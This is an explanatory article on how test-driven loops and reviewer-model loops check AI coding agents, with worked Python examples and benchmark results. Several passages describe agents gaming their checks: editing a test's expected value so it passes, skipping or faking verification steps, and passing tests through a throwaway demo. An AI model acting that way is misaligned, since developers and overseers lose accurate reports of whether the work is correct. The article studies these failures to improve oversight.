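# Adversarial review and test-driven loops as checks on AI coding agents

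## What coding agents do and what the two loops check

A coding agent is a language model that reads and edits files, runs commands and acts on the results until it judges a programming task done. OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and GitHub Copilot work this way. Agents write code faster than people can read it closely, so software teams have added automatic checks, including two loops. In a test loop, the agent runs tests, reads the failures and revises its code until the tests pass. In a review loop, a reviewer model criticises the code and the writer model revises it until a stopping rule ends the exchange. The reviewer may be a different model or a second copy of the writer.

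### From a request to a merged change

Suppose an online shop ships orders of 50 euros or more for free and charges 5 euros on smaller ones. A customer with an order of exactly 50 euros complains about a shipping charge, and a developer hands the complaint to an agent. Somewhere in the shop's code is this function:

```python
def shipping_fee(total):
    if total > 50:
        return 0
    return 5
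```

The fault is the `>`, which should be `>=`. To find and fix it, the agent works in what *The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) calls an agentic loop. The model calls a tool, reads the result and picks its next step, until it reaches the goal or a stopping condition. It might search the files for "shipping", open the right one, add the missing `=` and run the shop's tests. The test loop begins with that run, and if a test fails, the agent goes back to editing.

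A coding agent produces a patch, which is a proposed set of changes to a codebase. When the agent or a developer submits the patch for merging into the main version of the code, it becomes a pull request. Review can happen before or after submission. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) reports that many engineers at OpenAI run a reviewer model from the command line before they submit anything, and that the same reviewer then reads every pull request there. *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (Zhang, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) describes how a typical review tool works. When a pull request opens, the tool gathers the changed lines, the code around them and sometimes a map of which files depend on which. A model checks this material for problems, a filter may remove likely false alarms, and the tool posts the remaining findings as comments. If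 the model that wrote the patch then revises it and the reviewer checks it again, the process is called a review loop. Finally, a person merges the change, or it merges automatically under a rule the team has set.

Some reviewers can run the code, while others only read it (static review). Both kinds can flag correct code as wrong (a false rejection) or pass wrong code as correct (a false acceptance).

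### What a test can establish

A test runs a program on a chosen input and checks the result. The check itself is an assertion, a statement that has to hold for the test to pass:

```python
assert shipping_fee(50) == 0
```

This assertion fails on the faulty function. In the repair experiments of *On the Limits of Execution Traces for Repairing Assertion Failures* (2026), the model received the input, the expected output and the actual output when an assertion on a visible test failed. Here those values would be 50, 0 and 5, which is nearly enough to locate the bug.

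The source of the expected 0 is called the test oracle, and here it is the shop's shipping policy. *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) lists other possible oracles, namely an existing assertion, a reference implementation and a human reviewer's judgement. It also points out that running more tests does not confirm that the expected results are right. An agent that misread the policy as "more than 50 euros" would write a test expecting 5, and the buggy code would pass.

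The assertion on 50 is a fail-to-pass test because it fails on the old code and passes on the corrected code. Two more assertions check that an order of 80 ships free and that an order of 20 costs 5 to ship. These are regression tests, which pass before the change and should still pass after it.

Now suppose the agent writes `total > 49` instead. All three tests pass, so the patch is called plausible, meaning that it passes the tests it ran against, whether or not it is correct. But it wrongly ships an order of 49.99 for free. A hidden test, which the agent cannot see while it works, could catch this. The strength of this check depends on how much stays hidden. Wu and colleagues ask that both the content of the tests and their outcomes stay hidden until the final patch is chosen. On one benchmark in *On the Limits of Execution Traces for Repairing Assertion Failures*, however, the model learned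 that a hidden test had failed, though not which input had caused the failure, and it had up to five repair attempts. A pass after several such hints is weaker evidence that the patch is correct than a pass on a single attempt without hints.

Two measures describe how thorough a set of tests is. Code coverage is the share of the code that runs during testing. The assertions on 20 and 80 alone reach every line of `shipping_fee`, which gives 100% coverage, and both pass on the faulty version. Coverage records that a line ran, and only an assertion can show that it did the right thing. Mutation score is harder to satisfy. A tool plants small faults in the code, one at a time, and counts the share that make at least one test fail. For the corrected function, with `total >= 50`, four planted faults might give this:

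| Planted fault | Tests on 20 and 80 | Adding 50 | Adding 49.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| `>=` becomes `>` | missed | caught | caught |
| 50 becomes 49 | missed | missed | caught |
| `return 0` becomes `return 1` | caught | caught | caught |
| `return 5` becomes `return 6` | caught | caught | caught |
| Mutation score | 50% | 75% | 100% |

Coverage is 100% in every column. Even the last column accounts only for the faults that the tool planted, so a different misunderstanding of the policy could go undetected.

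### Oversight and its two aims

Oversight here means checking work that no person reads in full. In a talk on verifying code at scale, Trębacz said the goal is for people's ability to verify code to grow as quickly as AI's ability to produce it. By October 2025, OpenAI's reviewer was already handling more than 100,000 pull requests a day from outside the company.

Monperrus argues that human reviewers at the end of this pipeline mostly approve code without checking it carefully, because it looks right, the tests pass, and a careful review would take too long. The argument comes from a position paper with no new data, and the study it cites here covered ordinary code reviews at Microsoft, not reviews of agent-written code. The worry also applies to automated review, where Trębacz and colleagues call over-reliance a serious risk because teams could start to treat a review that finds no problems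 as a guarantee.

A check can be meant to catch honest mistakes, such as `total > 49`, or to catch an agent that games its checks or misreports its work. A loop that does the first can still fail at the second. Suppose the agent cannot get the assertion on 50 to pass, so it changes the expected value from 0 to 5. Every test now passes and the loop ends, but the customer still pays for shipping. The test loop helps with mistakes because each failure points the agent towards the fault, but it doesn't prevent this kind of cheating if the agent can edit the test files. The altered assertion would be visible to a reviewer model that reads the whole patch, but not to one that works from the agent's own summary.

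A check can also fail in this way unintentionally. Wu and colleagues recall a case from automated program repair, a field that used automated searches for patches well before language models. Some of its experiments repaired the interpreter for the programming language PHP, and the set-up let the patched interpreter help determine whether it passed its own tests.

Measurements of deliberate gaming are limited. OpenAI's writer and reviewer are the same underlying model given different tasks, and Trębacz and colleagues say they watch for signs of the model learning to get around its own checks. They have no direct measure of this, so they compare how often the reviewer finds actionable problems in agent-written and human-written pull requests, and have so far found it similarly effective on both. This is mildly reassuring, but a fall in comments on agent code could mean either better code or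 better evasion.

### Origins

Both loops are older than the models that now run them. Formal code review dates back to Fagan's 1976 paper from IBM, *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development*. A team of about four people, each with a role, went through a program in five steps: overview, individual preparation, inspection meeting, rework and follow-up. Fagan insisted that the team use the meeting only to find errors, not to look for solutions. The moderator, ideally someone from an unrelated project, then checked that the program's author had resolved every problem. If more than 5% of the material had been reworked, the team inspected all of it again. In one insurance program of 4,439 statements, inspections found 82% of all the errors ever discovered, though this was a single small project. A review loop still separates finding errors from fixing them, and the code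 still needs another review after the fix.

Test-driven development (TDD) took shape in the late 1990s as part of Extreme Programming, a method built on very short cycles of work. The Agile Alliance timeline quotes practitioners writing "we usually write the test first" in 1998, and Kent Beck's book on TDD followed in 2003. *Test-Driven Development* (2005) notes that developers had already applied the idea in various forms for decades. Beck describes the steps in *Canon TDD*, which he wrote partly to correct critics who thought TDD meant writing every test before any code. The programmer lists the cases to cover and turns one of them into a runnable test. The programmer then changes the code so that this test and all earlier ones pass, optionally tidies the code, and repeats the process with the next case until the list is empty.

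Language models were first used this way in 2022 and 2023, in methods that have since been superseded but set the pattern. *CodeT* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) had one model write many candidate programs and, separately, many tests. It ran every program on every test and grouped the programs that passed exactly the same tests. Each group's score was the number of programs in it multiplied by the number of tests they passed, so two programs passing three tests (a score of 6) beat one program passing four. The method returned a program from the top-scoring group. With OpenAI's strongest code model of the time, this raised the share of problems solved on the first answer from 47.0% to 65.8% on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming tasks. The method assumes that programs and tests are independent samples and that wrong programs rarely agree, but a model that misreads the shipping policy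 can make the same mistake in both the programs and the tests.

*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) used no tests. One model wrote an answer, criticised it and revised it, for at most four rounds. On code, the goals were speed and readability, and the share of programs GPT-4 optimised rose from 27.3% to 36.0%. On mathematics problems, the gain was close to zero. ChatGPT's feedback on its own solutions was "everything looks good" in 94% of cases, and gains passed five percentage points only when an outside source told the model whether its answer was wrong. The models could improve a working program by criticising it, but they were poor at noticing wrong answers. A year later, OpenAI trained a model to criticise code. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) presented it as a way to help people assess model-written programs. This work influenced the reviewer that OpenAI later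 deployed.

### The benchmarks behind the evidence

Much of what researchers know about the two loops comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Each of the three types of benchmark leaves something out.

*LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) uses 511 programming-contest problems from LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces, each solved by a single self-contained program. It records when each problem appeared so that others can test a model only on problems newer than its training data. The model gets the problem statement with a few example tests. Unseen tests, about 17 per problem on average, then determine whether its program is correct. LeetCode does not publish its hidden tests, so for its problems the researchers used GPT-4-Turbo to write programs that generate test inputs. They also left out problems with more than one correct answer, which makes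 the pass/fail judgments unusually reliable. The problems have no existing codebase for a patch to break, so LiveCodeBench can show whether a loop helps a model get an algorithm right but gives little evidence about whether the loop protects existing software.

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) is closer to an agent's daily work. The researchers started with about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. They kept the merged ones that resolved a reported issue, changed the project's tests, and had at least one fail-to-pass test, meaning a test that failed before the change and passed after it. This left 2,294 tasks. The model receives the issue text and a codebase averaging 438,000 lines, and must produce a patch. The fail-to-pass tests check the fix, and a median of 51 further tests check that existing behaviour still works. In 2023 the best model solved 1.96%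 of the tasks.

SWE-bench Verified is a cleaned subset of 500 tasks that OpenAI chose in 2024 after three engineers had reviewed each of 1,699 candidates. The model never sees the tests. By early 2026 the best score was 80.9%, and OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. Engineers audited 138 tasks that one of OpenAI's models had not solved consistently, and found serious flaws in the tests or the task description in 59.4% of them. One test imported a function by a name that the issue never mentioned, which made many valid solutions fail. All the leading models that OpenAI tested could also reproduce the original fix or details of the task text for some tasks, which suggests that their training data had included those tasks.

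OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro, then withdrew the recommendation: OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken, some because the tests are too strict and others because they let incomplete fixes through. Absolute scores on these benchmarks deserve little weight in the study of loops. Comparing the same model with and without a loop on the same tasks is safer, though a loop can't improve the result on a task whose fix the model has memorized.

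Review benchmarks measure whether a model notices what human reviewers noticed. *SWE-PRBench* (Kumar, 2026) uses 350 merged pull requests with substantive human comments, excluding those where AI tools wrote more than 30% of the discussion. A judge model decides which of the human-flagged issues the model's review also caught. In validation, the judge's kappa was 0.75, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Because the human comments serve as the oracle, a model gets no credit for finding a real bug that every human reviewer missed.

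Matching comments by their wording works badly, as Zhang and colleagues show with a pull request to a Telegram library. A human and Codex both warned that the new code would crash on the malformed input `[1]`, yet a standard measure of shared phrases scored the two comments at 0 out of 100. Their benchmark, c-CRAB, instead turns each human comment into a test. A coding agent revises the patch using the model's review, and the review succeeds if the revised code passes. The oracle problem remains, because a test can reject a valid fix. In another pull request, a human reviewer wanted a database field with no length limit, a `TextField`, while Claude Code spotted the same danger and suggested a longer limit. The test looks for `TextField` in the source code, so any other fix for the length limit would fail, much as valid fixes failed the over-strict tests in SWE-bench Verified.

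## How an agent works against a set of tests

The test loop has eight steps: obtain tests, confirm the new ones fail, edit the code, run the tests, read the output, revise, run the regression tests, and stop. In some tools, the model chooses when to run a test. In others, a harness, the ordinary program wrapped around the model, runs the tests on a fixed schedule and returns the results to the model.

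### One bug, three rounds

Suppose the online shop imports its suppliers' prices as text. A new German supplier writes 1,250 euros as `1.250,00`, and the import crashes. This is the function at fault, with its one existing test:

```python
def parse_price(text):
    return float(text)

def test_plain():
    assert parse_price("12.50") == 12.5
```

The existing test serves as the regression test. Such tests also give the model information before it edits anything. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) compared agents that could see the tests from earlier requests on the same codebase with agents that could not. Seeing the tests raised results by 4 to 5 percentage points for GPT-5.6 and Fable 5, partly because the tests showed agents the names and conventions that later work had to match.

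The loop now needs a test for the new behaviour:

```python
def test_german():
    assert parse_price("1.250,00") == 1250.0
```

The agent runs it on the old code first:

```
ValueError: could not convert string to float: '1.250,00'
```

This is the failure the shop saw. A misspelled function name or a missing package would also have made the test fail, but for reasons unrelated to the bug. *ExecCritic* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) introduces a harness that enforces this step. One agent has five attempts to write a test that fails cleanly on the old code. If none does, the loop never starts and the first patch goes to the final judge unchanged.

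In the first round, the agent swaps the comma for a point:

```python
def parse_price(text):
    return float(text.replace(",", "."))
```

```
ValueError: could not convert string to float: '1.250.00'
```

The message shows the text after the swap, so the agent can see that the thousands separator is still there. In the second round it removes the points before converting the comma:

```python
def parse_price(text):
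    return float(text.replace(".", "").replace(",", "."))
```

`test_german` passes. Then the agent runs the regression test, and `test_plain` fails:

```
assert 1250.0 == 12.5
```

The result is a hundred times too large, because the function has deleted a decimal point that it needed. The third version converts only prices that contain a comma:

```python
def parse_price(text):
    if "," in text:
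        text = text.replace(".", "").replace(",", ".")
    return float(text)
```

Both tests pass, so the loop ends. But the function now converts an American supplier's `1,250.00` to 1.25, where the original would have crashed and alerted someone. Further rounds would not help, because no test contains such a price. *Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation* (2026) reports an experiment with the same problem. All 55 of one model's first programs passed the visible tests, so the loop revised none of them, but five failed the hidden tests.

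How much information the model gets from a failed test depends on what the harness passes back. *Test-Driven Approaches to Software Engineering with Large Language Models* (Liang, Gan and colleagues, 2026) describes several levels of detail. A bare "fail" shows that something is wrong. An assertion message can add the expected and actual values, and a stack trace, which lists the function calls in progress at the point of failure, shows where to look. More detail can also add noise and raise costs.

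Sometimes the first failed test helps mainly by giving the agent information that the prompt left out. In *Is Three the Magic Number?*, Kiecker, Reichmann and colleagues (2026) ran two versions of one code-writing tool, one with the test cases in the opening prompt and one without. The first repair raised the number of completed tasks by an average of 4.6% when the prompt included the test cases, and almost tenfold when it didn't. After that, the two versions improved at similar rates.

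### Stopping, and running out of rounds

The loop normally ends when the tests pass, and a tool can be set up to require this. In Claude Code, a user can install a script called a Stop hook, which runs the tests whenever the agent tries to finish and blocks it from stopping if they fail. According to Anthropic's *Best practices*, Claude Code overrides the hook after eight consecutive blocks, so the agent can still finish with failing tests.

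The ExecCritic harness limits the agent to five revisions after the first patch, then submits the latest version whether or not it passes. The agent may also submit a failing patch earlier if it judges the test to be wrong. *Minions*, from the payments company Stripe, describes in-house agents whose code runs against the relevant tests from a collection of more than three million. If tests fail and no automatic fix exists, the agent gets one more try. After the second full run, the branch goes back to the engineer who requested it. Stripe's reasons are cost, time and diminishing returns. Returning the branch to an engineer also has a safety advantage, because a patch that a harness submits at the limit can look like any other patch unless the tool marks it as failing.

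A low limit on repairs seems to sacrifice little improvement. Kiecker and colleagues allowed up to ten repairs in several existing tools and found that the first three or four brought most of the gain, while those after the fifth to seventh added almost nothing. They used low-cost models and did not repeat every run, so the exact cut-off may not hold for stronger agents.

Most failed runs don't reach the step limit. *Writing Bug Reports for Software Repair Agents* (2026) counted 3,068 failures among 8,649 runs, each limited to 75 steps. A step is one turn of issuing commands and reading their output. Only 820 of the failed runs ran out of steps, while in 2,075 the agent submitted an incorrect patch. A team that investigates only the runs that hit the limit would miss nearly three-quarters of the failures.

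Some runs use up their budget because the agent isn't allowed to do what the task requires, for instance when it has no permission to change the source files. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) created such obstacles on purpose in *Knowing When to Stop*, and 34.0% of the blocked runs used up their budget. Adding a tool that let the agent hand the problem to a person cut that share to 6.7%.

### Who writes the tests

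The meaning of a passing test depends on where its expected results came from. In *TDD inside the agent loop*, Birgitta Böckeler of the software consultancy Thoughtworks describes three arrangements: a person writes the tests, the agent writes them and a person approves each one, or the agent writes and approves them alone.

When a person writes the tests, the expected results come from outside the model. If a developer takes an expected result of 1,250 from the supplier's price list, a passing test shows that the code gives that result for that input, provided the agent could not edit the test. If the person instead describes the cases in ordinary language and the agent turns them into tests, someone still has to check that the tests match the description.

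When a person approves each test, the value of a pass depends on how well they reviewed the test. A reviewer who knows the supplier would reject a test that expected 1.25, but a missing test for `1,250.00` is harder to notice. Anthropic's *Give Claude a feedback loop* recommends a version of this arrangement for bug fixes. The engineer asks for a test that reproduces the bug, confirms that it fails for the expected reason and commits it to the codebase. The agent then starts on the fix, while a hook blocks edits to the test files. Anthropic calls a pass on such a test proof that the bug is gone, but this is true only for the input in the test, and only if the expected value is right.

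Böckeler says the agent-only form is by far the most common, though she gives no count. In this form, a pass shows only that the code and the tests agree. As with the misread shipping policy, an agent that read `1.250,00` as 1.25 would build the mistake into both. Its test would still fail on the old code with the same error shown above and pass on the new code, so every step of the loop would have gone as planned. Böckeler argues that a failing test proves something only if someone checks why it failed, and in her trial agents sometimes skipped or faked that step.

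Teams can split the agent-only form between two sessions, so that one writes the tests and the other writes the code. This keeps the coding agent from fitting the tests to its patch. But Tao and colleagues caution that the separation covers only what each agent sees and may edit, and that both can still misread the request in the same way.

*TDD-Agent* (2026) takes the opposite approach and lets the agent change the code, the tests or both after a failure. After a pass, it prompts the agent to consider adding more tests. The agent can therefore correct a wrong test, which it cannot do when the tests are frozen, but a pass is less informative. Liang and colleagues note that when the agent succeeds after editing a test, the edit may have improved the specification or weakened the requirement, and only inspecting the edit can show which.

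### TDFlow and the difficulty of writing tests

If a person supplies good tests, how much of the remaining work can a model do? Han, Maddikayala and colleagues (2025), in *TDFlow*, built a system to find out, which Han and colleagues presented in March 2026 at EACL, a conference on computational linguistics. It divides the loop among four sub-agents, each a model with its own instructions and a few tools:

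- **Generate Tests** writes tests that reproduce the reported problem, and runs only when no person has supplied any.
- **Explore Files** reads the issue, the failing tests and their error messages, searches the codebase and proposes a patch. It cannot edit files or run commands.
- **Revise Patch** steps in when a patch does not fit the files it is meant to change. It corrects the patch's placement and leaves the new code alone.
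- **Debug One** takes a single failing test, steps through it with a debugger and writes a report on why it failed.

After each patch, the system runs all the tests and starts one Debug One agent per failure. It sends their reports and every earlier patch back to Explore Files, which writes a new patch against the original code so that a bad early edit can't stay in the files. After ten rounds without full success, the system submits the patch that passes the most reproduction tests without breaking a regression test.

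On SWE-bench Verified, TDFlow solved 94.3% of tasks with the benchmark's human-written tests and 68.0% with tests it had generated. Each task cost $4.12 with generated tests and $1.01 with human-written ones. When every generated test for a task was a genuine fail-to-pass test, TDFlow solved 93.3% of tasks. Han and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle is writing tests that capture the issue, and that agents already solve such tests at human level.

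The direction of this result is convincing, but the size of the gap is less so. The human-written tests that guided TDFlow also scored it, so the 94.3% measures success on tests the system had seen and isn't comparable with ordinary scores on the benchmark, where the tests stay hidden. The percentage also appears to leave out 45 of the 500 tasks, which the system could not run. OpenAI's audit found that some of the tests rely on names that the issue never mentions. These names give the system hints that a developer writing tests before any fix exists could not provide. The 93.3% has a different weakness, because tasks for which a model can write valid tests are probably easier to solve.

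ExecCritic allows a cleaner comparison because it holds the repairing model fixed and changes only the source of the tests. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved.

| Repairing model and benchmark | No tests supplied | Tests from the same model | Official tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6, SWE-bench Verified | 81.5 | 85.7 | 89.7 |
| GPT-5.6, SWE-Bench Pro | 61.6 | 62.3 | 73.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-35B, SWE-bench Verified | 61.2 | 57.3 | 69.4 |

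Qwen, a much smaller model, did worse with its own tests than with none. Only 22.2% of its attempts produced a genuine fail-to-pass test, compared with 87.8% for GPT-5.6. When Qwen used GPT-5.6's tests to repair code, its score rose to 65.3%. So bad tests can keep a model from reaching a correct patch, and a stronger model's tests can help a weaker one.

On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.6 scored only four points higher with the official tests than with its own, but on SWE-Bench Pro the gap was eleven points. Tao and colleagues suggest that the gap is larger on Pro because its tasks require more separate behaviours, while each generated set of tests concentrates on one. A typical Pro task has three fail-to-pass tests, compared with one on Verified. Over-strict official tests could also explain part of the gap, since an agent that sees them learns of requirements that the task description leaves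 out. Writing tests therefore still looks like the harder part of large changes, but for small bugs it looks much less difficult than it did from TDFlow's figures.

### Guiding, choosing and accepting

When TDFlow worked from human-written tests, it used the same set for three purposes that call for different tests: guiding each revision, choosing which patch to submit if the rounds ran out, and judging whether that patch succeeded.

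A test used to guide revision needs to fail informatively and run quickly. `test_german` did this well, although it checked only one price. A test used to choose among candidate patches has to distinguish correct patches from nearly correct ones, which is much harder. Wu and colleagues' benchmark, SWEPatchTest, measures both abilities. The best system wrote genuine fail-to-pass tests for 59.29% of tasks, but its tests also accepted every correct candidate and rejected every incorrect one for only 9.21%.

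If wrong programs can pass the tests, more attempts can raise an agent's success rate only up to a limit. Suppose 20% of a model's programs are correct, and every correct program passes the tests, as does one in ten of the wrong ones. Out of 100 programs, 20 correct ones and 8 wrong ones pass. A tool that generates programs until one passes will return a correct one 20 times out of 28, or about 71% of the time. In general, if a share *p* of programs is correct and a share *f* of the wrong ones passes, the limit is *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*f*). Generating more programs doesn't raise this limit because it changes neither *p* nor *f*.

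Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) showed in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* that this limit holds for any computing budget. When they counted the harm done by wrong programs that pass the tests, the best number of attempts was often below ten. Better models may not remove the problem, since *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) reports that stronger models more often produce wrong outputs that pass fixed checks.

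If the same tests also decide final acceptance, all 28 programs pass and the measured success rate is 100%, although 8 are wrong. Only tests that were not used to choose the programs can reveal these errors. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) explains why using tests to guide an agent causes the same problem. When the loop ends once the visible tests pass, those tests act as a reward, and far more programs can pass them than meet the specification. Wu and colleagues cite an experiment on one model's patches that passed the visible tests, in which 22% failed the hidden tests before any revision and 26% failed them afterwards.

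However, keeping the acceptance tests out of the loop can lead to incomplete work. In *Building to the Test* (2026), agents asked to produce a software library built too little of it when they couldn't see the tests. With the tests in the loop, they passed by putting the tested behaviour into a throwaway demo and left the library unused or missing. A team can reduce the risk of incomplete work by giving the agent plenty of visible tests and holding back others that check the same requirements on different inputs. If a held-back test fails and the team shows the agent the output, the agent can use that test as guidance, so the next patch needs a new held-back test for its final check.

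## Does writing its own tests first make an agent's code better?

Experiments from 2026 provide little evidence that an agent's code is better when it writes its tests before the code rather than after. Agents do better when they can run accurate tests and fix what fails, but tests that require the wrong behavior can make their code worse.

### The argument for writing tests first

The case for writing tests first comes from human practice, and *TDD inside the agent loop* goes through its aims one at a time. One is to stop the tests from copying the code's mistakes. Suppose an agent has already written the version of `parse_price` that turns the American price `1,250.00` into 1.25. If the agent runs the function to find out what a test should expect, it will put 1.25 into the test, which then can't expose the bug. An agent that writes the test first has no output to copy, so it has to take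 the expected value from the request.

Writing the test first also lets the agent see it fail before changing the code. A test that calls the wrong function or contains no assertion may pass whatever the code does. If a test fails on the old code and passes on the new code, it has detected at least one difference between them.

Full TDD also has the agent work in small steps. When an agent has changed only a few lines since all the tests last passed, those lines almost certainly caused any new failure, so the agent has little code to search for the bug.

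*TDD-Agent* offers a further reason. To write a test, a model has to specify an input and the expected result, which may lead it to resolve ambiguities and edge cases before it writes the code. In that case, writing the test helps even if nobody runs it.

Each premise can fail. An agent that misreads the request can still repeat the mistake in both the test and the code. A test can fail on the old code because it expects something nobody asked for. An agent also usually receives the whole request at once, so it may write far more code than the current test needs.

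Testing first can also make some bugs harder to foresee, because finished code often shows where it is likely to break. For example, an agent has more reason to consider how `parse_price` handles an American price, which also has a comma, after it has written the function's comma check.

### Agents that test a lot and agents that hardly test

All of this assumes that an agent's own tests affect its work. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) examines that assumption with 5,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified. In 3,000 of the runs, six models from late 2025 each attempted all 500 tasks. They used mini-SWE-agent, a simple harness that gives the model a command line. Its prompt advised the models to test edge cases but left the rest up to them.

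The models differed widely in how often they wrote tests. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote at least one new test file in 83.6% of tasks and solved 74.4% of all tasks. GPT-5.2 wrote one in only 2.4% of tasks and solved 71.8%. Kimi K2 Thinking wrote test files in 97.6% of tasks and solved 63.4%.

These figures compare different models, so a model that rarely writes tests may be better at fixing bugs for other reasons. They also count only new test files. An agent could run the project's existing tests or a quick command-line check without being counted, so the 2.4% figure may understate how often GPT-5.2 checked its work.

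Many of the test files did little automatic checking. In its solved tasks with test files, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an average of 20 statements that printed a value and only five assertions. A printed value can help an agent understand the code, but it can't make a test fail. The models also didn't usually start with tests. In solved runs with test files, the first test file appeared on average 41% of the way through, although agents would have spent some of the earlier steps reading code.

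To separate the effect of testing from differences between models, Chen and colleagues reran four of the models with a changed prompt. They told two to write at least one new test file and the other two to write none.

| Model | New instruction | Tasks solved before | Tasks solved after | Change in tokens read per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write tests | 359 | 359 | +9.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Write tests | 371 | 366 | −3.7% |
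| Kimi K2 Thinking | Write no tests | 317 | 304 | −49.0% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | Write no tests | 300 | 291 | −32.9% |

None of the changes in the number of solved tasks was statistically significant. When instructed to write tests, GPT-5.2 went from writing no test file to writing at least one in 93.2% of tasks. It solved 27 tasks that it had failed before and failed 27 that it had solved, so its total did not change. With only one run per prompt, ordinary variation between runs could explain both groups.

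These results don't rule out a benefit from self-written tests. For Kimi K2 Thinking, the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 6.4 percentage points to a gain of 1.2, so giving up test files may have lowered its score by several points. The reduction in text read per task, about half, is much clearer. The experiment also varied whether agents wrote tests but didn't control when they wrote them, so it provides little evidence about writing tests first.

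### Tests written first can contain the same mistake

Böckeler ran a small experiment that comes closer to testing whether it matters if the tests are written before the code. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote programs from scratch for three tasks: checking medical appointment codes, turning raw data into a report, and managing loyalty points. Only some runs included instructions to follow TDD, but every run had to reach at least 80% code coverage, so the agent wrote tests either way. Claude Opus 4.8 then ranked the solutions without being told which method had produced them.

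Each of the five rankings included two TDD solutions and at least two others. A TDD solution came first once and last four times. Mutation scores did not differ consistently between the two groups. On the appointment task, the TDD runs scored 93.6% and 93.2% with about a third as many tests as the other two runs, which scored 89.6% and 92.3%. On the loyalty-points task, however, the TDD runs scored 85.6% and 85.2%, while the runs without TDD scored 86.9% and 89.4%.

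After seeing which runs had used TDD, Opus suggested a reason for the rankings. The other runs had planned the whole design before writing any code. The TDD runs had built theirs one test at a time, tended to keep whatever structure the first test led to, and left out behaviour they had no tests for. This explanation is plausible, but it comes from the same model that made the rankings.

The rankings deserve little weight. Three of the five covered the report task and reused the same two programs written without TDD, so the experiment had only six such programs. Opus also judged one of the reused programs inconsistently. It found no correctness bugs in the first ranking but noted in the third that the program crashed on special numeric inputs such as `Infinity`. Böckeler describes the sample as very small and notes that none of the runs followed TDD perfectly.

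Individual bugs from the experiment are more informative, because one clear case is enough to show that writing a test first doesn't guarantee an independent check. In one TDD run on the report task, the program added employee counts to a total in dollars, and one of the agent's tests expected that wrong total. In other TDD runs, the agent wrote its tests before the code, but the tests called the program to calculate the "expected" answer and then compared the program's output with it.

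*TDD-Agent* reports better results from writing tests first. In its simplest experiment, the researchers asked three models to write tests before their programs on 224 LeetCode problems from LiveCodeBench. On all three models, this prompt beat five alternatives, including several that asked for a plan or step-by-step reasoning. The table shows the percentage of problems solved on the first answer. The middle row shows results for the same prompt without the instruction to write tests.

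| Prompt | GPT-5-mini | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 53.1 | 45.4 | 39.6 |
| TDD prompt without the tests | 68.4 | 67.3 | 43.8 |
| Full TDD prompt | 70.0 | 67.9 | 44.9 |

The tests added less than two points for every model. Most of the improvement over the plain prompt remained without them and came from the rest of the prompt, which led the models to reason before answering. GPT-5-mini ran on its lowest reasoning setting, so it had more to gain from such a prompt. A model that already reasons at length might gain less.

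The full TDD-Agent system also runs the tests and revises them along with the code, for up to ten rounds. Its evaluation used 455 tasks from RepoEval, a benchmark in which the model fills in a missing function in one of eight Python projects. With GPT-5-mini, TDD-Agent completed 78.2% of tasks, compared with 61.3% for mini-SWE-agent. The scores were 90.8% and 84.2% with DeepSeek-V3.2, and 59.3% and 53.0% with Qwen3-Coder-30B.

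These are substantial gains, but only a small part of them comes from writing the tests early. When each model wrote tests and then code, with no further rounds, it scored between 1.5 and 2.9 points higher than when it wrote the code directly. Letting the models then repair their code against those tests, without changing the tests, brought GPT-5-mini to 70.1% and DeepSeek-V3.2 to 79.6%. Both models scored about two points higher than that when they had no tests and reviewed and revised their code over several rounds. The largest improvement came from letting the models correct the tests as well, which added 8 points for GPT-5-mini and 11 for DeepSeek-V3.2.

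At least for these models, the first tests therefore seem to be a poor fixed target. Revising them helped, and the tests caught more planted faults over successive rounds. But most of the functions still wrong at the end passed the agent's own final tests, so those tests either didn't check for the mistake or expected the wrong result.

### A test that fails can still be wrong

ExecCritic provides the strictest check of the idea that a test can be trusted once it has failed on the old code. It gives the repair agent only tests that have failed in this way, as TDD requires. Even so, Qwen-3.5-35B solved fewer SWE-bench Verified tasks with its own tests (57.3%) than without them (61.2%).

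This can easily happen when the test writer misunderstands the request. Suppose a customer asks for free shipping on orders of 50 euros or more, and the agent writes a test that expects it from 40 euros. The test fails on the old code because that code charges shipping on a 40-euro order. The repair agent then lowers the limit to make the test pass, which may replace a correct patch with a wrong one.

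A better check is to run the test on a correct solution as well, to confirm that it is a fail-to-pass test. A developer with a new bug report has no correct solution, but a benchmark does. Tao and colleagues used this to train a specialised test writer. They first trained Qwen-3.5-35B on 5,000 examples of a stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, writing tests for other software projects. This raised the share of tasks where it wrote a fail-to-pass test from 22.2% to 39.6%. Doubling the number of examples brought no further gain.

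The next stage was reinforcement learning, in which the model tries a task many times and training favours the attempts with the highest reward. The system ran each test on the old code, on the correct solution and on up to eight other patches already known to be right or wrong. A test received no reward unless it was a fail-to-pass test. If it was, its reward depended on balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of correct patches the test accepts and the share of wrong patches it rejects.

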